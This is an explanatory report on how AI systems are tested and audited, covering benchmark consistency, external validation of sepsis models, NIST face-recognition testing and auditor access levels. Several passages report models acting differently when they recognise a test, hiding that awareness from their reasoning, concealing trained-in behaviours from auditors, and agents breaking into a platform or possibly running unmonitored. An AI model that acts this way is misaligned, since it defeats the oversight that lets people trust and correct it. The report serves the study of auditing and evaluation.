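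The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. Kelly and colleagues added a stricter one, the chance that all 16 answers are right when a model answers each of the four questions in a family four times. If a model gets one question right in five of six attempts, its usual score on that question is 83%. The chance that four answers picked from those six are all right is 33%, because only five of the 15 possible picks leave out the wrong answer.

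The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models on single tries became large on this stricter measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's gap behind GPT-6.2 Astra grew from 6.6 to 29.4 percentage points.

Arithmetic explains some of this fall. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers right in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and about half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

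A deployer needs to know whether a model's errors are erratic or constant, because running the model several times and comparing the answers can expose only the erratic ones. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and giving it four chances at each question raised that only to 97.9%. Its errors were nearly all constant, so asking the same model again would be almost useless as a check. For the same reason, asking a model one question 10,000 times is not the same as running 10,000 independent trials.

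Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several slightly older models had got wrong, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Individual volunteers without tools answered 91% of the original questions from each family correctly, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. People did worst on mathematics and logic, while 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging where something was. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. A deployer who assumes that software able to do hard things can also do easy ones will therefore tend to check the wrong outputs.

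### Testing a model without its surroundings

Kelly and colleagues tested each model without search tools, other software or standing instructions, so that the scores would reflect the model alone. This suits a comparison of models, but a hospital or bank uses a model together with an interface, filters and staff, any of which can change the error rate.

For example, Claude Opus 5.5's safety filters blocked 1.6% of its answers to these harmless questions. This lowered its score on the stricter measure from 67.4% to 63.0%, although the model had not got those answers wrong. In another setting, the same filters might prevent a serious mistake, and a test of the model without them would not show this benefit.

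The people who use a tool can have a larger effect. Suppose a tool misses 10% of tumours, and radiologists who read every scan carefully catch four-fifths of those. Together they miss 2%. If the radiologists come to rely on the tool and catch only one-fifth of its misses, the hospital misses 8% with the same software. Testing the tool on archived images gives a 10% miss rate in both cases.

This problem is especially serious for driving assistance that needs a human supervisor. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that supervising a car that mostly drives itself is monotonous and that drivers' attention lapses. Many drivers also trust the technology too much. A track test with an alert professional at the wheel would miss both effects. Waymo's cars have no driver, but they can ask remote staff for information in confusing situations. Their crash record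 therefore reflects the whole service, and it isn't evidence for the safety of a rival with similar software and a worse support centre.

### Questions that leak into the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers use to compare models. Developers train general-purpose models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, which can include published test questions and their answers. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 70% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions in the test. It will score 76%, and testers cannot tell from the score which part comes from memory.

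Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 new questions, published 112 and kept the other 432 private. This protects the test, but outsiders cannot check the private questions for ambiguity or wrong answer keys. They have to rely on Google, which built the test and has its own models in the ranking, although OpenAI's models took the top two places. The questions also become less private as the test is used. A tester who runs a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there, and promises about what the developer will do with them are hard to verify.

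Familiar material can mislead a model even when the exact test questions have not leaked into its training data. Kelly and colleagues found that in about 8% of the wrong answers, a model had solved a well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise because it missed a detail that had been changed in the question. A tool that has learned from textbook cases could make the same kind of mistake with a patient who differs from one of those cases in only one important respect.

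### Models that recognise a test

Capable models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. This undermines the assumption that trials resemble real use. Running more trials does not solve the problem, because models may recognise those as tests too.

In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be, even on the same task. The effects were small on average, but with employees of AI companies, who are among the people most likely to test a model, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* It is becoming harder to measure how often this happens, because newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they have recognised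 the person, as older ones sometimes did. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors also need samples of a model's behaviour in real use. Steinhardt objected that checking random samples does not let anyone anticipate a new problem. Both points seem right. Samples from real use avoid the artificial setting of a test, but auditors can collect them only after the system has begun to affect people, and a random sample will usually miss a rare failure for the same reason that a small test does.

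The evidence on this problem concerns general-purpose models that follow conversations. A narrow model that only marks shadows on X-rays has no comparable way to detect who is asking. But many providers now build hiring or medical tools on top of general-purpose models, which brings the problem into high-risk uses.

### What testers propose instead

If ordinary driving yields too few dangerous moments, a tester can look for them deliberately. Suppose a system can fail only in one known kind of situation, which makes up one case in 1,000. To keep its overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000, it has to fail in fewer than a tenth of those situations. About 30 trials of that situation without a failure can show this, compared with 30,000 trials in ordinary driving. But the tester has to know where the failures are and how common those situations are, and the result doesn't account for kinds of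 failure that nobody thought of.

Simulation makes such trials cheap and avoids putting the public at risk. Kalra and Paddock list it among the methods that should supplement test-driving, along with scenario tests, mathematical modelling and focused tests of hardware and software. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This provides some evidence about deaths, though Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to settle the matter. However, the result depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces the cars' sensors and other people's reactions, and on whether the software's own fatal mistakes would resemble those of human drivers.

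Waymo uses a safety case, not mileage, to decide whether to release new software, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process works. This is sensible because a new version has no record of its own. However, outsiders can examine the argument in the safety case only as far as the company lets them.

Kelly and colleagues want testers of general-purpose models to report how consistently a model succeeds as well as how often. Their method carries over easily to high-risk tools. A buyer could run the same hundred job applications through a screening tool several times, with small changes that should not matter, such as section order or date format, and count how many applicants get a different result. The buyer would not need to know who would have been good at the job. But the test can show only that a tool is unreliable, because a tool that rejects the same good applicants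 every time would get a perfect score.

The remaining proposal is to release a system in stages and make stronger claims about it as evidence accumulates. Kalra and Paddock argue for pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, and for rules that safety boards review on a schedule as results come in. Under the rule of three, 3,000 uses without a failure would support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. The provider could then extend the system to uses where that limit is low enough.

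A pilot still tests the system on real people. A driverless fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would kill three people on average over the 275 million miles in the original calculation. Whoever approves a pilot therefore has to decide at the start, before the provider and its customers come to depend on the system, how many failures would end it.

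## What have independent tests found that developers' own tests did not?

Once a system is in use, people other than its developer can test it on cases from a place or time not used to build it, which statisticians call external validation. One of the best-documented examples concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early.

The software company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The tool uses each patient's electronic record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, updating the score about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

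Epic's information sheet put the model's area under the curve (AUC) at 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021) wrongly describes the AUC as the share of patients that the model classifies correctly.

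Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the claim on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed sepsis in 1,709 of the 2,552 stays where it occurred (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. The model found 33% of the sepsis cases, compared with the roughly 18% that a hospital would find by picking the same number of stays at random.

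Even that overstates the model's value, because staff had already given antibiotics in time to most of the patients it correctly flagged. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, and staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from hospital billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Epic's figures showed how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised and billed for, whereas hospitals buy such a tool to find cases their clinicians have not yet recognised.

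### Inputs that encode the answer

The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one, a problem researchers call label leakage.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect across 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

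| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff also ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so an alert in the last row carried no information. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because records also contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that didn't use doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell between the second and third rows, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the AUC of Epic's model.

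A developer can make this mistake in good faith. Hospital records contain many signs of what staff were thinking, and a model trained on those records will use these signs if they help predict the outcome.

### Epic's reply

Epic told MedCity News that the 2021 study had left out the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that customers could see the full formula. It also objected, according to Healthcare Innovation, that Michigan had set the alert threshold too low, and cited a South Carolina hospital group where Epic's system was associated with 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients.

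The objection about the threshold is weak because Michigan Medicine used a score of 6, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, and with a higher one the model would have missed more than 67% of cases. The point about fine-tuning is better, but if the model needs tuning at each hospital, a new customer can learn little from accuracy figures from other hospitals.

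Epic's strongest evidence is about benefit to patients rather than accuracy. MetroHealth, which ran a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, reported that patients whose caregivers saw the model's warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A tool that ranks patients poorly may still help if it makes staff act faster on some of them, an effect the Michigan studies did not measure.

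### A claim that held up

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic says the Michigan study did not prompt the work, because development began in February 2021, four months before the study appeared. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records.

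This time, outside researchers confirmed the developer's figures. Epic staff had told the researchers in a video call that the AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90. The old version, run on the same patients with its scores hidden, did worse at every site.

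The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% doesn't count people who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

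Staff could see the new version's alerts, which may have inflated its measured accuracy. An alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis included those orders. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff at a Massachusetts hospital group. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

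The hospitals were Epic's customers or were considering the new version, so none of these tests was strictly independent. The hospitals' researchers could still publish what they found, whether it was good or bad for Epic.

### How a true figure can mislead

The Massachusetts data show how much the choice of patients affects an AUC. Across all visits, the AUC was 0.89 on the consensus definition of sepsis, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, for whom staff are most likely to need help. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those people had sepsis. Including them raises the AUC because it is easy to score a patient with sepsis higher than someone with a sprained ankle.

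The measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers evaluate each visit or each score. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, one of the four systems in the 2026 study, the new version's AUC was 0.90 when the researchers counted each visit once, but 0.76 when they judged every score by whether sepsis followed later in the stay. The second figure is closer to what a nurse responding to alerts through the night experiences.

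The old version's performance also varied between hospitals. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, so a developer that had tested it only at the best site could honestly have reported a figure above Epic's original range. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the old version did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

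Selective reporting can produce a gap between developers' results and independent ones even when nothing differs between hospitals. Suppose a developer builds 20 models that are each right 80% of the time, tests each on a different group of 200 patients and reports only the best result. That model will score about 85% by luck alone. It will still be right 80% of the time on new patients, so an independent test will appear to show a decline.

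Algorithms usually perform somewhat worse on outside data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, a 2022 systematic review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng, compared the internal and external results of 86 algorithms that read medical images. Performance fell at least slightly for 81% of them. For 24%, it fell by 0.10 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the gap between Epic's original claim and the Michigan result.

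### Legal research tools

Definitions caused a similar dispute over language models for lawyers. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put just over 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted a response as a hallucination if the answer was false or cited a source that did not support it. By that standard, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

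The advertisement may have been true in a narrow sense, since a link can lead to a real case that does not support the answer, but a lawyer who relied on that answer in court would still be in trouble. The percentages do not measure error rates in everyday use, because some of the questions contained deliberately false premises and the researchers tested versions from 2024, which are well behind current models. But the tools' sellers had published no comparable error rates, so customers had only the advertisements to rely on.

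### A permanent public test

Developers of face recognition software have less freedom to choose a test that favours their product. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a permanent test that any developer can enter for free. Developers submit compiled programs that fit NIST's interface, and NIST runs them on its own photographs. NIST (2020) treats the programs as black boxes, so developers do not have to reveal how they work. NIST publishes the accuracy results beside the developers' names and updates them roughly every month. NIST reports that one round used 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people.

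The software does two main jobs. In one-to-one matching, it checks whether two photographs show the same person, for example at a passport gate. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database for a face, for example when the police try to identify a suspect. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person.

In 2019 NIST reported how these errors differed between groups, after testing nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by less than a factor of three. On good-quality photographs from official applications, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones. The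 pattern for East Asian faces was reversed for a number of algorithms developed in China, which suggests that the faces used in training affect the error rates.

An overall accuracy figure can hide differences of this size. Suppose a passport gate wrongly accepts one impostor in 10,000 from one group and one in 100 from another, and the second group makes up 1% of travellers. The overall rate is about one in 5,000, which looks close to the first group's rate.

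*New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that in one-to-many searches of 1.6 million US mugshots, false positives were more common for African American women. Such errors could lead to false accusations. But the algorithms differed widely, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that for six suppliers, the differences in false positives between demographic groups in such searches were undetectable. The association represents the industry, but its point is fair because a buyer needs to know how a particular algorithm performs. For one-to-one matching, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* provides a table of error differences by age, sex and race, updated in March 2025.

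The test also shows where vendors have improved and where they are still weak. In January 2026, a new algorithm from Entrust ranked 178th in one category, up from 289th for its predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the one-to-many test. The company reported first place in every mugshot scenario, including a search among 12 million people, and over 40% fewer errors in identifying visa applicants than its 2025 submission, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). Vendors advertise the categories they win, but buyers can look up the others, which they could not do if each vendor had commissioned its own test.

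NIST tests prototypes from developers' laboratories, so a police force may be using different software from the version tested. Patrick Grother of NIST warns in a slide presentation that customers may keep old algorithms after much better ones have appeared. The test also leaves out the people who use the results. In a police investigation, the software may return a list of similar faces even if the suspect is not in the database, and an officer then has to decide whether any of them is the right person.

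### Recalls of medical devices

Medical AI has no test like NIST's, so researchers who want to study devices as a class have to use indirect evidence such as recalls. Nearly all AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The maker does not have to test the device on patients first.

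Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the US regulator's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. The US health department said it could not confirm the study's numbers, according to Healthcare Brew (2025).

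*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, suggests a weaker link between recalls and the lack of a clinical study. It examined 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Before adjustment, the figures resemble the earlier result, with recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But devices that combine software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%), and Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for this. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

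Missing validation may therefore make recalls more likely, but the size of the effect is unclear. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy. A manufacturer may recall a scanner for a physical hazard unrelated to its AI. Software that misses tumours can also stay on the market if nobody compares its output with the patients' outcomes.

### Which systems get an outside test

Outside researchers tend to study products that many people use, because the results matter more, and products that staff already complain about. The systems they test are therefore not a random sample. The Epic model was in hundreds of hospitals and sent frequent alerts, so it attracted an unusual number of studies. A surprising failure also makes a better paper than a routine confirmation.

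Failures can look more common than they are if outsiders mostly test the tools that are likely to fail. If 100 of 1,000 tools perform much worse than their developers claim, and outsiders test half of those but only one in 20 of the rest, they will publish 50 failures and 45 confirmations. More than half of the tested tools will have failed, compared with a tenth of all the tools.

Selection can also favor good results. Hospitals like to announce successful projects, and a developer can cite whichever outside study suits it, as Epic did. Hospitals with the staff and data to run a validation may also be better at tuning a model. NIST reduces these problems by testing every submission the same way, but developers still decide whether to submit.

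Most medical AI has had little outside testing of its effect on patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of the devices cleared by US regulators have had such a test.

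## How much access does an outside tester need?

Outside testers could evaluate face recognition and sepsis software without looking inside the products. NIST ran sealed programs on its own photographs, and the Michigan researchers compared sepsis scores with their hospital's records. This was enough because both were studying outputs and had plenty of good data. Other claims are harder to check this way, such as the claim that a model behaves just as well when nobody is testing it.

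*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels. A tester with black-box access can only send a system inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access gives access to the whole model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the documents and data behind it.

### Queries only

Black-box access is enough to measure an error rate or a selection-rate ratio, since these depend only on a system's inputs and outputs. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives evidence about the system itself and works for any kind of model.

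A tester who can only send queries to a system can find faults but cannot show that there are none. If a CV-screening tool rejects everyone who mentions one particular college, the tester will discover this only if they happen to try that college. Casper and colleagues add that such a tester cannot examine the system's parts separately. When a medical chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and another firm may build on the same model without the filter.

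The tester also has to assume that it gets the same answers as everyone else. Cen and Alur treat this as guaranteed, but a provider that recognises the tester can change the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted those ads in Japan. The library then looked clean to the regulators, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its ads systematically.

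A provider can hide a bias by falsifying only a few answers. Suppose an auditor tolerates a gap of *ε* between two groups' selection rates, the true gap is *d*, and the smaller group in the test has *n* people. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by at most 1/*n*, so the provider has to change at least (*d* − *ε*)*n* answers to pass. The hiring tool in the earlier example selected 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, a gap of 0.10. If the auditor tolerated a gap of 0.05, five false answers out of 200 would be enough.

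Auditors can plant cases for which they already know the true output, for example from trying them in the ordinary product. If the provider cannot spot the planted cases, 20 of them have about a 40% chance of exposing those five false answers, and 100 have a chance of more than 90%. Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider answer a much larger set of cases and using encryption to hide which answers the auditor reads. The provider then has to falsify many more answers to be reasonably sure of passing, which makes it easier to catch. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that a company can also show the auditor a fair model and deploy a different one afterwards.

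### Looking inside the model

A neural network uses learned numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. A tester with grey-box access may see some activations, or the probability that the model gave to each possible answer. Probabilities can show that a model narrowly avoided a mistake, and they allow more precise estimates from the same number of queries. But a tester cannot tell from them whether a developer removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to show it.

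A tester with white-box access, which includes the model's weights, can train the model further and see whether a suppressed ability comes back. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. The tester can also calculate which small change to an input is most likely to cause an error, instead of guessing.

Access to a model's internals can sometimes help support a claim that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Even if it gives balanced answers to a thousand questions, it might not do so on the next one. The auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not treat conservatives and liberals differently if nobody can tell from its activations which of the two a user claimed to be. However, methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

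The best argument for white-box access is that models can recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements of its model Mythos Preview. The model's written output mentioned that it might be in a test at a rate of 0.8%, while its activations suggested such awareness at a rate of 6.5%. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed passages about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A tester limited to queries cannot edit a model's reasoning and would have seen only the 13.2% rate. Apollo tests models for developers, so it has an interest in getting this access, but the experiment supports its argument.

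### Documents, data and staff

Some faults are easier to find in documentation and data than by testing the model. Anyone with the list of inputs to the first Epic sepsis model could have seen that it included antibiotic orders. Records of internal tests can show whether a developer reported only the best of several results. Casper and colleagues point to researchers who searched widely used training sets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Interviews with staff can reveal whether a company follows its written procedure for releasing a model.

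Documents cannot show how well a system works, and a company can choose which ones to hand over. The provider of a high-risk tool often lacks data on real outcomes, so a tester may need the deployer's cooperation more than the provider's source code.

### Does more access find more faults?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on three tasks. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the internal signals the networks received, the number of queries and the size of the networks.

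In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions in simple classifiers. Once the auditing network was large enough, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two average outputs.

Access mattered much more in the second task, where the auditor had to detect whether a developer had answered a different question from the one asked. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Access to internal signals raised the average AUC from 0.5 to about 0.7.

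The third task was to spot lies by four large language models. With access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts, the auditor achieved an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it achieved with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layer. Access to more layers barely improved the score on average. But when the models told kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on, its score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some of these lies more access lowered the score.

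The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and learned from artificial data, so the exact figures will not apply to commercial products, but the general pattern is still useful. A regulator that wants to know a hiring tool's selection rates should ask for more applications before asking for the weights. If it suspects the provider of faking answers, it should ask for some of the model's internals.

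Access also helps only if the auditor can use it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With its best tool, which had a second model write many text openings for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. That tool does not read activations, but ordinary chat products do not let users supply openings for the model to continue. White-box tools helped on some models, but none matched the best black-box tools overall, and one cut the success rate to 22.3%.

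In some attempts, a tool produced the right evidence but the investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to draw the right conclusion. A more skilled investigator might have gained more from access to the tested model's internals. The choice of auditor can greatly affect the results. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), two AI auditors, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, disagreed widely about how often the same model complied with harmful requests.

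### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". It defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It uses "frontier" to mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. In a frontier AI audit, the auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to information that is not public.

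| Level | Time and rough cost | Main evidence | What it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; output probabilities; some documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; incident records; wider interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
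| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All internals and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

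At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. The auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one in use. Only levels 3 and 4 aim to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their dates for levels 3 and 4 depend on large investments starting soon.

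The levels are meant to keep an auditor from being right about one component but wrong about the company. An auditor may find a public chatbot safe while the company's staff use a riskier version, or the company may relax a filter after the audit. Auditors of high-risk tools can make the same mistake. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a product built on a frontier model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. Auditing the model alone is not enough either, because it does not show how a hiring tool built on that model ranks applicants. A small maker of hiring software would also struggle to pay $300,000 for each audit, so the scheme does not transfer directly to such firms.

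Many of the nearly 50 co-authors work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from more auditing. Still, some developers have already granted fairly deep access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also told METR how they used these models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without humans knowing, a conclusion nobody could have established from public products.

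Access is often much narrower. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. Six days is less than even level 1 normally allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers can also refuse access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Government agreements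 and new laws cover only part of this gap.

### The developers' objections

Developers worry about trade secrets, security, privacy and cost. Even grey-box access can leak secrets, because an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and design from its output probabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Training data and test cases can contain personal information. Supervising outsiders takes up staff time and can delay a release.

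The security worry is well founded, since attackers target testers too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems. Around the same time, a bug exposed a database that accidentally contained some output from sensitive models. METR found no sign that the attackers had reached it.

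Developers have ways to address most of these worries. A developer can let an evaluator run white-box tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. It can also give the evaluator a mock model for writing a test, then run the finished test on the real one. For the most sensitive work, evaluators can go to a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Temporary accounts limit what a thief could use, and confidentiality agreements allow the developer to sue an evaluator who breaks them. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a bigger risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another.

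These replies are convincing about trade secrets, since financial auditors see secrets all the time, but weaker about theft, because every additional account is another one that can be stolen. It is also hard to design an interface that is flexible enough for a good audit but doesn't let a clever user reconstruct the weights. If the developer runs the test on the evaluator's behalf, the evaluator has to trust the developer to report the result honestly.

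### An attested test, step by step

Hardware can reduce how much the developer and tester need to trust each other. Many modern processors can set up a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used one to run a test that kept the questions hidden from the developer and the model hidden from the tester.

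1. The tester and a regulator agree on the test. The protected area starts a program that anyone can inspect, and the hardware signs a statement of which program is running. The developer and the tester check the statement, then send in the model and the test in encrypted form.
2. The program calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of the model. This is a short string that changes if anybody alters even one of the weights. Publishing it commits the developer to that exact model without revealing the weights.
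3. The program runs the test inside the protected area. The hardware then signs a record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, using a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. The record goes into a public log.
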